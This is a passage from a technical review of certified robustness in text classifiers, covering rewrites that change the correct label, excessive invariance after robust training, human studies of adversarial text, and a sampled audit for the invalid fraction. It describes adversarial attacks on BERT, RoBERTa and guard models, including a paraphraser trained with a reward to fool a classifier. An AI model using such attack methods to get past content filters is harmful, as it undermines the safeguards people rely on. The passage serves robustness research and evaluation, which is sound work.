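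A generator's rewrites must be checked again for each task, because for some tasks even a perfect paraphrase can change the correct label. For example, a classifier that distinguishes formal from informal writing should give different labels to "I would be grateful for your assistance" and "help me out, please", although they make the same request.

A definition of robustness can allow for label changes by giving each rewrite its own label. In La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's semantic robustness, a rule might negate a film review, and the classifier should then change its answer. They compare the classifier's average performance on the rewrites with its normal performance, allowing a small drop. This avoids the false assumption that labels never change, but good average performance does not guarantee that the classifier is right about each rewrite.

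### Texts without a clear label

The four steps assume that O gives every text one label, but some texts have none. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* puts such inputs in a "garbage class" and does not count them as invariance adversarial examples. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's oracle similarly rejects any text outside the task, such as a mushroom risotto recipe submitted to a film-review classifier.

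If a generator turned a review into a recipe, a certificate covering the recipe would not prove that the classifier had given it the wrong sentiment. It would still prove that the classifier labels the recipe positive or negative, because those are its only labels. If the label were positive, a website that counts positive reviews would include the recipe. Whether this matters depends on the application, but the certificate provides no useful assurance about such a text.

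In the data that Casadio and colleagues used for the chatbot filter, 680 of the 6,800 questions leave it unclear whether the chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine. The researchers put these in the positive class as a precaution. This choice also determines which rewrites are valid. A rewrite that turns a clear question about being human into a vague one keeps the positive label and is valid, but one that turns an unrelated question into a vague question about being human changes the label and is invalid.

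Zhang and Sun take the strictest view of uncertainty. They count every classifier as non-robust on an input that could have either of two labels, because any prediction would be wrong for one of them. With two classes, they prove that the share of such inputs is at least twice the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on unaltered inputs. If 10 percent of texts had two equally likely labels and the rest were clear, the best classifier would be wrong on 5 percent of all texts but could not be robust on the full 10 percent. This standard is too strict for most text tasks, because one dissenting reader would make robustness on a text impossible.

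A less demanding approach is to recognise a label only when enough people agree on it. In the tradeoffs paper's image experiments, an alteration counted as successful only if the judges reached 70 percent agreement on a new label. Such a threshold removes doubtful cases from the count of invalid members, so the count depends on where researchers set it. It does not make a certificate sound if the set contains "the film was bad" as a rewrite of "the film was good", because readers readily agree on both labels.

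## Evidence that robust training makes models ignore changes of meaning

Classifiers with only ordinary training receive few certificates, so developers add robust training, which trains a classifier to give altered versions of an input the same label as the original. If some alterations change the correct label, the classifier learns to ignore a difference that matters, and it may also ignore that difference in texts that no certificate covers. This failure to respond when the correct label changes is called excessive invariance. The clearest evidence for it comes from images. Studies of text also suggest that it occurs, but the cause is less certain.

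### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In 2020 it was the only image dataset on which researchers could train classifiers to withstand large changes, and many considered the problem nearly solved. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* tested such classifiers on digits altered until people read them differently.

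In the main tests, no pixel could change by more than ε on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each digit, a program looked for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the pixel values towards that image's as far as ε allowed. The researchers made 100 images this way and altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. At ε = 0.4, they agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the handmade ones. They all agreed on the label for 98 out of 100 untouched digits.

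One of the classifiers had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at ε = 0.4. It gave 96 of the 100 automated images their original label, but it agreed with the human judges on only 63 percent of those images (the paper's introduction says 60 percent) and on 12 percent of the handmade ones. These results depend mostly on how many images changed their label, because a classifier that never changes its prediction must be wrong on 37 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second. They confirm that the guarantee was false, but they don't show that robust training caused the errors, since a conventional classifier might have missed the same changes.

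The researchers compared conventional and robustly trained classifiers on the images that people had relabelled. At ε = 0.3, a conventional classifier agreed with people on 33 percent of these images, while one robustly trained for that ε agreed on none. They also trained a series of classifiers with ε ranging from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training ε increased, and even values below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

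Robust training also did harm at larger perturbation sizes than it protected against. A classifier trained at ε = 0.3 kept 92 percent accuracy under attacks of that size but only 7 percent at 0.4. Yet training at just ε = 0.2 made a classifier worse at detecting label-changing perturbations of size 0.3 and above. If text classifiers behave similarly, invalid members in a training set could cause errors on sentences far outside S(x).

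The effect also appears beyond MNIST, which is an unusually simple dataset. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make small edits that change what an image shows. Robust classifiers did very poorly on the edited images. Their confidence and accuracy on the unedited training images also varied with how close each image was to its edited version.

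### Overly robust features

These classifiers do well on ordinary test images, which is puzzling because a classifier that overlooks the difference between a 3 and a 5 should do badly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives two conditions under which such a classifier can still do well. First, the data must not contain images of different digits within ε of each other, because no classifier could be robust on both. MNIST seems to have no such pairs, because its digits have been centred and straightened. Second, the data must contain an overly robust feature, which predicts the label and is hard to alter but does not determine what people see. One example is the number of bright pixels. It should be a weak predictor of whether a shape is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and it still does after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

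The researchers illustrate this with a small mathematical model in which the correct label is 1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals half the label, so its sign always gives the correct answer. Another feature, x₂, is also 1 or −1, but in general it matches the label only slightly more than half the time. Suppose the dataset's collectors removed unusual cases, so that x₂ matches the label in 99 percent of the remaining examples.

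An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the correct label, but not the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore keeps 99 percent accuracy under attack when scored against the original labels (ignoring a little labelling noise in the full model). But the attacker can make it wrong every time if it is scored against the correct labels for the altered inputs.

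Something similar could happen with film reviews. If nearly every review that mentions a certain director is positive, a classifier can rely on the director's name. Its prediction will then stay the same under any rewrite that keeps the name, including one that changes "good" to "bad", and the classifier will still do well on test reviews from the same source. Good test accuracy is therefore weak evidence against excessive invariance.

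An experiment on MNIST supports this explanation. The researchers rotated and shifted the digits during training to make features other than the digit's shape less useful. Robustness at large ε became harder to achieve, and the resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than a conventional classifier.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, a certified method from Ye and colleagues that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. They then tested the models with a synonym attack and an antonym attack. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack replaced one word and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

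In one task, MNLI, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The researchers left out examples whose label was unlikely to change when an antonym was swapped in, such as pairs of questions that were already not duplicates. The table gives their results in percent, including results for balanced training, their proposed remedy.

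| Task and model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Conventional | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| | Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Conventional | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| | Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |
| QQP, BERT | Conventional | 90.8 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
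| | SAFER | 90.9 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| | Balanced | 90.8 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| QQP, RoBERTa | Conventional | 91.2 | 18.9 | 40.5 |
| | SAFER | 91.3 | 4.9 | 46.1 |
| | Balanced | 91.0 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

SAFER cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two-thirds in every case, but it raised the success of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered examples barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On MNLI, training with smaller batches strengthened both effects, which makes it more likely that they are connected.

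The experiment's weak point is that nobody checked the labels of the antonym edits. Chen and colleagues assume that most of these edits change the label, but acknowledge that some do not. When an edit preserves the label, the model is right to keep its prediction, but the test still counts this as a successful attack. Robust training could therefore raise the measured success rate by making the model better. Suppose 20 percent of antonym edits preserve the label, and training reduces the share of these on which the model wrongly changes its prediction from 40 to 10 percent. The success rate would rise by 6 points, about as much as it did for BERT on MNLI, even though the model had improved. RoBERTa's rise of 11 points is harder to explain this way, but testing the explanation would require human labels.

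The antonyms also came from a separate source, the dictionary database WordNet, so the experiment does not directly measure the effect of invalid members of S(x). But the two sets of words may overlap, because Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from close neighbours in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, where antonyms can be neighbours too. SAFER may therefore have trained the models to ignore some of the replacements that the antonym attack later used.

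The tradeoff also did not appear in every test. Adding or removing negations instead of using antonyms showed a tradeoff on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. A2T, an adversarial training method that protects less well against synonyms, reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 21.7 percent on MNLI but left that of antonym attacks at 56.5 percent. On QQP, it made both attacks on BERT less successful. Some protection against synonyms may therefore do no harm, with the tradeoff appearing only under stronger training.

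Balanced training uses a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o of each input x. Let d be the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation. The version in the table adds the following term to the usual training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)).

The term is zero when the antonym version is farther from x than the synonym version by at least a margin m. The model therefore learns to keep synonyms close and push antonyms away. With this term, both attacks succeeded less often than under conventional training, but synonym attacks succeeded much more often than with SAFER. Because the training used the same kind of antonym edits as the attack, the results don't show how well the remedy would work on other changes of meaning.

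### Training on generated rewrites

The experiments by Casadio and colleagues are closer to the case of a learned perturbation set, because they trained their filters on boxes around generated rewrites. They drew these boxes only around positive sentences. At each step, a search finds the point in the box where the filter does worst, and training pushes the filter to label that point positive.

For the chatbot filter, the paper reports recall, the share of questions about being human that the filter catches, and precision, the share of the filter's positive answers that are correct. A footnote swaps the two definitions, but the normal reading is almost certainly right because the main text uses it, for example when it links higher recall to fewer missed questions.

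With the larger of two GPT-based embedding models, robust training raised recall from 87.3 to 99.8 percent but lowered precision from 96.7 to 60.2 percent. If half of the test sentences are positive, as in the full dataset, the filter's false alarm rate on the other half rose from about 3 to about 66 percent. A filter that calls everything positive would have 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision, so training moved this filter most of the way toward that behaviour. Verifiability rose from 0.35 to 11.6 percent. A single false alarm does little harm here, but frequent ones would annoy users by making the chatbot repeatedly tell them that it is a machine.

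Invalid rewrites are one possible cause, because training teaches the filter to label them positive. The size of the boxes is another, because the filter is trained to label every point inside them positive.

A comparison of embedding models suggests that the size of the boxes matters more than the number of invalid rewrites. All the models received the same rewrites, so the number of invalid ones cannot explain why precision fell by only 11 points with a small BERT-based model but by 33 and 37 points with the two GPT-based models. The boxes of the GPT-based models were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger in volume, though some of that difference may only reflect the different scales of the embeddings.

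Casadio and colleagues also tried removing rewrites whose embeddings were not similar enough to the original's. With the larger GPT-based model, precision recovered only to about 63 percent. Invalid rewrites could still be the cause, because two sentences with different labels can easily have similar embeddings and so pass the filter.

There is some evidence that invalid rewrites contributed. On the medical questions, precision with the same embedding model fell by only 7 points, and human judges found fewer label-changing rewrites by Vicuna in that data. But the datasets differ in other ways, including how ambiguous their original labels are. To separate the effect of invalid rewrites from that of box size, researchers could train on human-checked rewrites while keeping the boxes the same size.

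Whatever the cause, most of this filter's false alarms occurred outside the boxes verified for it. Only 18 of 40,270 altered negative sentences fell inside those boxes, far too few to account for the false alarms, so a check confined to the verified regions would have missed the problem.

Training a model only for consistency can make it give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this in a model that answers questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it only to reduce the difference between its answers to a question and to a paraphrase, it learned to give every question the same answer, such as "Yes", which reduces the difference to zero. They prevented this by adding a second loss term that rewards correct answers. However, this remedy relies on valid paraphrases.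 If a paraphrase changes the question, training the model to give it the original's answer would teach the model an error.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) selects its paraphrases more carefully. It trains guard models, which screen text for harmful content, to treat paraphrased responses alike, after a language model has discarded paraphrases that change the meaning. It measures consistency by the label flip rate, the share of paraphrase sets in which the guard's label changes. A guard that gave every response the same label would also score perfectly, so a low rate is desirable only if the guard still recognises harmful responses.

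### Graphs with a known correct class

Establishing the correct label for a text takes human judgement. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) avoided the need for this by using artificial networks of linked nodes. Each node belongs to one of two classes, links mostly to nodes of its own class and has features correlated with its class. Because the researchers knew the rule that generated the networks, they could calculate a node's most probable class before and after an attacker changed its links. They call a classifier over-robust at a node if its prediction was correct before the attack and stays the same after the most probable class has changed.

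Common perturbation sets for graphs allow a fixed number of link changes. Most nodes have few links, so even a few changes can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. When features only weakly indicated a node's class and the researchers allowed as many changes as the node had links, they found a class-changing alteration in the sets of 60 percent of the test nodes.

They then measured what share of a classifier's apparent robustness was over-robustness. If predictions survive 10 link changes on average but the correct class changes after 7, that share is 30 percent. For a graph convolutional network, a common type of classifier for such data, it was 30.3 percent in the same setting. Adding label propagation, which lets the classifier also use the known labels of other nodes, reduced the share to 20.9 percent without lowering accuracy.

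The size of the effect depends on the attack. With a stronger attack, which changed the network's predictions sooner, over-robustness was 11.4 percent. These classifiers had no robust training, so the study shows that ordinary training can produce excessive invariance and that this invariance raises a standard robustness score. It does not show whether robust training makes the problem worse.

### Whether the tradeoff is avoidable

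Gosch and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in their setting if each prediction is judged by the class of the altered input, as in the exact-in-the-ball risk. On this account, the conflict comes from perturbation sets that include label changes, not from robustness itself. The proof offers little practical help with text because it needs a reference that already gives the right class for every altered input.

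Some existing models treat paraphrases consistently and still detect changes of meaning. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that match images with captions. CLIP and several related models scored paraphrased captions about the same as the originals, but scored captions with a changed meaning clearly lower. SigLIP models were less consistent on paraphrases and close to chance on changes of meaning. These models differ in many respects, so comparing them can't show what robust training would do to any one of them.

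*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Adversarial training often improved robustness without reducing ordinary performance. Training on paraphrases gave weak, inconsistent gains and sometimes made the models less robust. However, models with overly robust features could maintain their ordinary performance even if they had become insensitive to some changes of meaning.

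The most direct remedy is to train on label-changing examples with their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested this on images by training classifiers on the two kinds of adversarial example, either together or one after the other. The classifiers still became more robust to one kind and less robust to the other, depending on the training procedure.

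## How often human judges find that rewrites change the label

The harm from invalid members depends partly on how common they are. To measure this, people have to read a sample of rewrites and decide which label each should have. Casadio and colleagues did this for the kinds of rewrites they used to build their semantic subspaces. Most of the larger studies instead looked at texts that had already fooled a classifier, and label changes are much more common among those texts.

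### A random sample of 290 rewrites

Two annotators each compared 290 rewrites with their originals. Vicuna wrote 100 of these, 50 for the questions about being human and 50 for the medical questions. The other 190 came from simple rules, such as deleting a character or repeating a word. The annotators scored similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3. They also decided whether the positive label was correct for the rewrite, and could answer "unsure". The table shows their decisions about the label as percentages, with the first annotator's figure before the second's.

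| Rewrites | Number | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about being human, rules | 110 | 88 / 85 | 1 / 5 | 11 / 10 |
| Questions about being human, Vicuna | 50 | 78 / 70 | 20 / 24 | 2 / 6 |
| Medical questions, rules | 80 | 90 / 97.5 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 2.5 |
| Medical questions, Vicuna | 50 | 88 / 74 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 26 |

The annotators thus found the wrong label on 10 and 12 of Vicuna's 50 rewrites of questions about being human, but on only 2 and 0 of its medical rewrites. The medical rewrites lost the original meaning about as often. The annotators gave 26 and 30 percent of them one of the two lowest similarity scores, compared with 26 and 24 percent of the rewrites about being human. The labels changed less often because a distorted medical question is usually still medical, while a question about being human easily turns into a question about something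 else.

A rewrite's grammar did not indicate whether its label had changed. Both annotators rated at least 94 percent of Vicuna's rewrites as perfectly grammatical. The rules often produced bad grammar but rarely changed the label.

A rewrite can also receive a high similarity score and still change the label. In one example, the original question is whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human". The rewrite is "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators scored the two as similar in meaning but decided that the label had changed. The rewrite replaces "you" with "it", so the question is no longer about the chatbot. Even the original is a borderline case, since Casadio and colleagues elsewhere list this rewrite among the altered versions of negative sentences.

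The annotators often disagreed about which rewrites had the wrong label. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29 for the label, compared with 0.43 for grammar and a higher value for similarity. The label figure may overstate the disagreement, because most answers were "correct" and the measure tends to be low when answers vary little. The answers were also coded as 1 for correct, 2 for wrong and 3 for unsure. If the calculation used these codes as numbers, it treated "unsure" as further from "correct" than "wrong" is.

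The disagreement still affects any single rate drawn from these results. The published percentages do not show how many of the 10 labels the first annotator marked wrong are among the 12 the second marked wrong. At least one annotator objected to 24 percent of the rewrites if the overlap is complete, and to close to 44 percent if there is almost none. How "unsure" is counted matters even more for the medical rewrites, where counting it as invalid raises the rates from 4 and 0 percent to 12 and 26 percent. Samples of 50 also leave a wide margin of error.

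### Rewrites that fooled a classifier

An attack keeps a rewrite only if the classifier changes its label. This makes invalid rewrites more common among the ones it keeps, because a good classifier should change its label when the correct label changes.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 50 are invalid. The classifier rightly changes its label on 45 of the invalid rewrites and wrongly changes it on 45 of the 950 valid ones. If an attack counts every label change as a success, half of its 90 successes are invalid, although only 5 percent of the generator's rewrites are. A better classifier would make fewer mistakes on the valid rewrites, which would raise the invalid share of the successes further.

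The rate of label changes among successful attacks measures how many of a classifier's apparent failures are real. A developer judging a certificate needs the rate among all rewrites in the set, including those that don't fool the classifier. An attack would find no successful rewrites in a certified set, even if many of the rewrites in it changed the label.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest of these studies by number of judges. Its 378 participants judged more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8 percent of the originals and 71.9 percent of the altered texts. Across attacks, that share ranged from 55.4 percent for BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to suggest words, to 87.5 percent for IGA, which searches for substitutes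 with an evolutionary algorithm.

The 28 percent disagreement rate on altered texts probably overstates how many were invalid, because participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11 percent of the originals. If they misread altered texts as often as originals, about 22 percent of the altered texts had changed sentiment. For BAE and CLARE, the same calculation gives about 43 percent. Some of these texts may have had no clear sentiment, so readers would have had to guess. Participants rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.6 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.4 for originals.

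Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers gave a text the wrong label, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious and were harder to understand. A tighter limit on changed words would therefore not have made these attacks more valid.

For *TCAB* (2022), Asthana, Xie and colleagues collected 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 of these texts on a five-point scale, and the median rating matched the original label for 67.6 percent of them. The rate was about 81 percent for the three abuse datasets and between 48 and 52 percent for the three sentiment datasets. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", so the classifier's new label, positive, was correct.

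The two studies give different results for some of the same attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that IGA kept the label in 87.5 percent of cases, whereas Asthana and colleagues found that no attack kept it in more than 73.9 percent on average. Scoring probably explains part of the gap. Asthana and colleagues counted a median rating exactly in the middle of the scale as a changed label if the original was positive, negative or abusive, so the 32.4 percent of labels counted as changed include texts that had only become unclear.

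A generator that learns to fool a classifier can produce many more invalid rewrites than an ordinary paraphraser. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) rewarded a paraphrase model for rewrites that lowered a sentiment classifier's confidence in the correct label. Rewrites received no reward if automatic checks found that they contradicted the original or differed too much from it in meaning. Three of the researchers then judged rewrites of 41 financial news sentences, looking only at rewrites that had fooled the classifier. They did not know which method had produced each one.

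By the judges' majority vote, the trained model kept the correct label in 59 percent of cases and a competing word-level attack in 50 percent. Before this training, the same paraphraser kept it in every case, though it fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 sentences. So rewrites that fool a classifier can all be valid if the generator makes few mistakes and the classifier is fragile. The reward changed what the generator produced. During training on film reviews, for example, it learned to rewrite a statement that a film "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye" to say that the film hits it. A developer who trains a generator this way to find harder test cases should expect many invalid ones, even with automatic checks.

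### Substitutes checked against a dictionary

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used the WordNet dictionary instead of human judges to check 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. About 20 percent were synonyms in the sense used in the original sentence, while 75 percent were synonyms of the word in another sense. For instance, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it".

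They also looked at lists of candidate words before an attack chooses among them, which is closer to sampling members at random. For each word that another attack had changed, they took the 30 nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. On average, about 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, only 0.2 in the right sense, and none were antonyms. About 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. When BERT filled in the blank instead, the average list had 0.4 synonyms and 0.06 antonyms. Jia and colleagues used a similar vector space for their certificates, but their shorter, filtered lists are probably much cleaner.

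These figures don't measure how often the label changed. The classifier sorted news stories by topic, and a poor synonym seldom turns a sports story into a business story. WordNet also leaves out many words that would be acceptable in context. Chiang and Lee's results therefore give good reason to doubt that the words in a perturbation set are all synonyms when it is described that way, but they don't show how many members are invalid.

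### Rewrites by newer language models

Two more recent studies used language models to produce rewrites in bulk, but they relied on automatic evidence that the rewrites were valid.

For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They report no validity rate for the 265,000 paraphrases, and instead use the answers of 34 language models to infer that the meaning was preserved. Average accuracy was 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which they take as a sign that the versions are equivalent. But accuracy would also be equal if the two versions contained similar numbers of faulty paraphrases.

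Lunardi and colleagues' other evidence is that models gave more distinct answers to a question as paraphrases were added, whatever the order. This would happen with bad paraphrases too, because adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers. They plan manual checks, but until someone does them, it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy they found on paraphrased questions comes from the models and how much from paraphrases that changed the correct answer.

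In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), a language model generated 5,673 variants of 100 school mathematics problems, and 78.9 percent passed a series of automatic checks. The checks included a test that the quantities were unchanged and, for most kinds of variant, a language model's judgement that the meaning was unchanged.

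The remaining 21.1 percent is not an estimate of how often paraphrases are invalid, partly because only 573 of the 4,473 accepted variants were paraphrases. Others contained typing errors, irrelevant sentences or conflicting instructions, and some were deliberately unanswerable. A variant could also fail for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as adding too little text. Conversely, a judge model may accept some variants that a person would reject. Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of the judgements with human ones.

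Neither study provides a human-judged rate to replace the one for Vicuna. A better generator would also not resolve the borderline cases on which the two annotators disagreed, because those depend on the task's boundary between labels.

### The embedding error

Casadio and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no new human judgements. They start with regions that should contain only sentences of one class, and a set V of embeddings of sentences from other classes. The embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one point from V:

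embedding error = (number of regions containing a point from V) / (number of regions).

In their experiments, the regions were the boxes around positive sentences, and V came from altered versions of negative sentences, 40,270 for the questions about being human and 12,709 for the medical questions. A box counted as an error only if the verifier had also proved that the network labels every point in it positive.

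Very few verified boxes contained a negative sentence, and none of the medical ones did. For the questions about being human, five of the seven combinations of embedding model and training had at least one box with a negative sentence, and the worst had three out of 3,400, or 0.09 percent.

The denominator of 3,400 includes boxes that the verifier could not verify. In the worst case, it had verified about 22 percent of all 3,400, or 744, so the rate among verified boxes was about 0.4 percent. For a network without robust training, the rate was one in about 87, or 1.1 percent. Both rates are still far below the 20 and 24 percent that the annotators found for Vicuna's rewrites.

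The number of faulty boxes also doesn't show how many sentences each one contains. The three faulty boxes held 101 altered negative sentences in total, and a single box held 72 with another network. One such sentence was "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?" Casadio and colleagues attribute some of these cases to noisy labels. The dataset's negative class includes "are robot you you a", which could easily be a scrambled version of a positive question.

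The embedding error differs from the human ratings mainly because V contains only rewrites of sentences already known to be negative. Vicuna's question about taking pleasure in conversation is a rewrite of a positive sentence, so it is not in V, and the embedding error does not count it even if it was used to draw the box and therefore lies inside. Including such an invalid rewrite in a verified box raises generalisability, another measure in the same experiments. Generalisability is the share of altered positive sentences that fall inside verified boxes, and it is calculated as if every rewrite of a positive sentence were positive.

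An accurate classifier also keeps the embedding error low, because the verifier cannot certify a box that contains a negative sentence the network labels correctly. The measure therefore detects only negative sentences that the network misclassifies.

The share of sets containing an invalid rewrite can be much higher than the share of rewrites that are invalid. As a rough calculation, if one in five of Vicuna's rewrites is invalid and the errors are independent, a set with five such rewrites has a 67 percent chance of containing at least one invalid member (1 − 0.8⁵). The true share of such sets is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster around originals that are hard to rephrase. It may be lower still among verified boxes, which may not be typical of the rest. But the embedding error does not rule out a high share.

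Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is not "as severe as one might fear", although they add that this may vary with the application. They note that errors affect only a few boxes, which a developer could in principle remove. This argument is fair for negative sentences that come from elsewhere and happen to fall inside a box, but not for a box's own rewrites, because a developer can't remove a faulty box without first knowing that one of its rewrites is invalid. Checking the rewrites is feasible, since the 744 verified boxes in the worst case contain at most about 3,700 Vicuna rewrites, which one person could read in about 31 hours at 30 seconds each.

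## Estimating the invalid fraction with a sampled human audit

The published rates belong to particular generators, inputs and tasks, so a developer who certifies a classifier over a new learned set has to measure the invalid fraction η again. An audit does this with a random sample. People label some of the rewrites, and a statistical bound extends the result to those that nobody read. The auditor:

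1. fixes the generator, its settings and the pool of inputs;
2. draws n inputs at random and has the generator rewrite each one once;
3. gives the rewrites to readers, who label them without seeing the originals;
4. counts the rewrites whose label differs from the original's, a number x;
5. computes a bound on η from x and n.

### Deciding what to measure

The invalid fraction is η = P(O(x') ≠ O(x)), where x is a random input from the pool and x' is a random output of the generator for that input. The pool should match the inputs that receive certificates. If a developer certifies only questions about being human, including rewrites of small talk in the sample would give an estimate of η for a different set of inputs.

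The generator includes the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and any filter that discards rewrites. Changing any of these can change η. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so an audit at 0.7 would have given little information about the answers at 1.0.

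Because η is a probability over draws, it weights each rewrite by how often the generator produces it. A rewrite that appears in half of all draws counts fifty times as much as one that appears in 1 percent. If the pipeline removes duplicates before it builds the perturbation set, the auditor should sample from the deduplicated rewrites.

### Labelling without the original

The annotators in Casadio and colleagues' study saw the original and judged whether its label still fitted the rewrite. That is a leading question, because someone who has just read "are you one?" may find the question about being human in a vague rewrite when a reader who saw only the rewrite would not. The classifier sees only the rewrite, so the reader should label the rewrite without seeing the original, choosing from the full list of labels.

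Hiding the original works only if the reader can't guess its label. If every rewrite in a batch comes from a positive sentence, the reader will soon notice. The auditor can prevent this by mixing in rewrites of negative sentences and some unaltered originals. The originals also show how often readers disagree with the dataset's labels on unaltered text. If an original turns out to be mislabelled, the auditor should correct O(x) before counting, because a faithful rewrite of that sentence would otherwise look invalid.

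Readers can still judge whether a rewrite preserved the meaning, but they should do so afterwards, with both texts in view. Their answers help explain why a rewrite is invalid but aren't used to calculate η.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose the n rewrites are independent draws. The number of invalid ones, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) η^k (1 − η)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rewrites out of n. This formula goes from a known η to the likely counts, whereas the auditor knows the count x and wants η. The Clopper-Pearson interval solves the problem by keeping every value of η under which a count as extreme as x would not be too surprising. Its upper limit U and lower limit L are the solutions of

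P(X ≤ x) = α/2 when η = U, and P(X ≥ x) = α/2 when η = L.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05. The upper limit falls below the true η only when the count is so low that, under the true η, the probability of a count that low or lower is under α/2. The upper limit is therefore too low with probability under α/2. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses η with probability at most α. Because counts are whole numbers, the interval usually misses less often than that and is somewhat wider than necessary.

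The first annotator in Casadio and colleagues' study found the wrong label on 10 of 50 Vicuna rewrites of questions about being human. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval for η of about 10 to 34 percent, so Vicuna may get as few as one in ten of these rewrites wrong or as many as one in three. If η were 34 percent, only about 2.5 percent of such samples would contain 10 or fewer invalid rewrites, and if η were 10 percent, about 2.5 percent would contain 10 or more. The second annotator found 12, which gives an interval of 13 to 38 percent.

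A developer who needs only an upper bound can put the whole of α on that side. When readers find no invalid rewrite at all, the equation becomes (1 − U)^n = α, and its solution is

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

With 50 rewrites and none invalid, U is 5.8 percent. The two-sided version, which Nazeri and colleagues use, replaces α with α/2 and gives 7.1 percent. The simplest textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, has zero width here, as if the invalid fraction were known exactly.

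Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. Their rule of three approximates the upper bound on its rate as 3/n, or 6 percent for 50 patients. The rule works only for 95 percent confidence, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula. At 99 percent confidence, 50 rewrites without a failure give a bound of 8.8 percent.

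### How many rewrites to label

Rearranging the zero-failure formula gives the sample size needed to show that η is below a target t. Readers must label at least ln α / ln(1 − t) rewrites and find none invalid. For a target of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, this is 299 rewrites, and for 0.1 percent it is 2,995. At 30 seconds per rewrite, a single reader would need about two and a half hours for the smaller sample and 25 hours for the larger.

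These are the smallest possible samples, and they make no allowance for bad luck. A generator with a true η of 0.1 percent, ten times better than a 1 percent target, still produces at least one invalid rewrite in 26 percent of samples of 299. The auditor can plan a larger sample that tolerates a few:

| Invalid rewrites allowed | Rewrites needed to show η < 1% | Chance of passing if η is 0.1% | Chance of passing if η is 0.5% |
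|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

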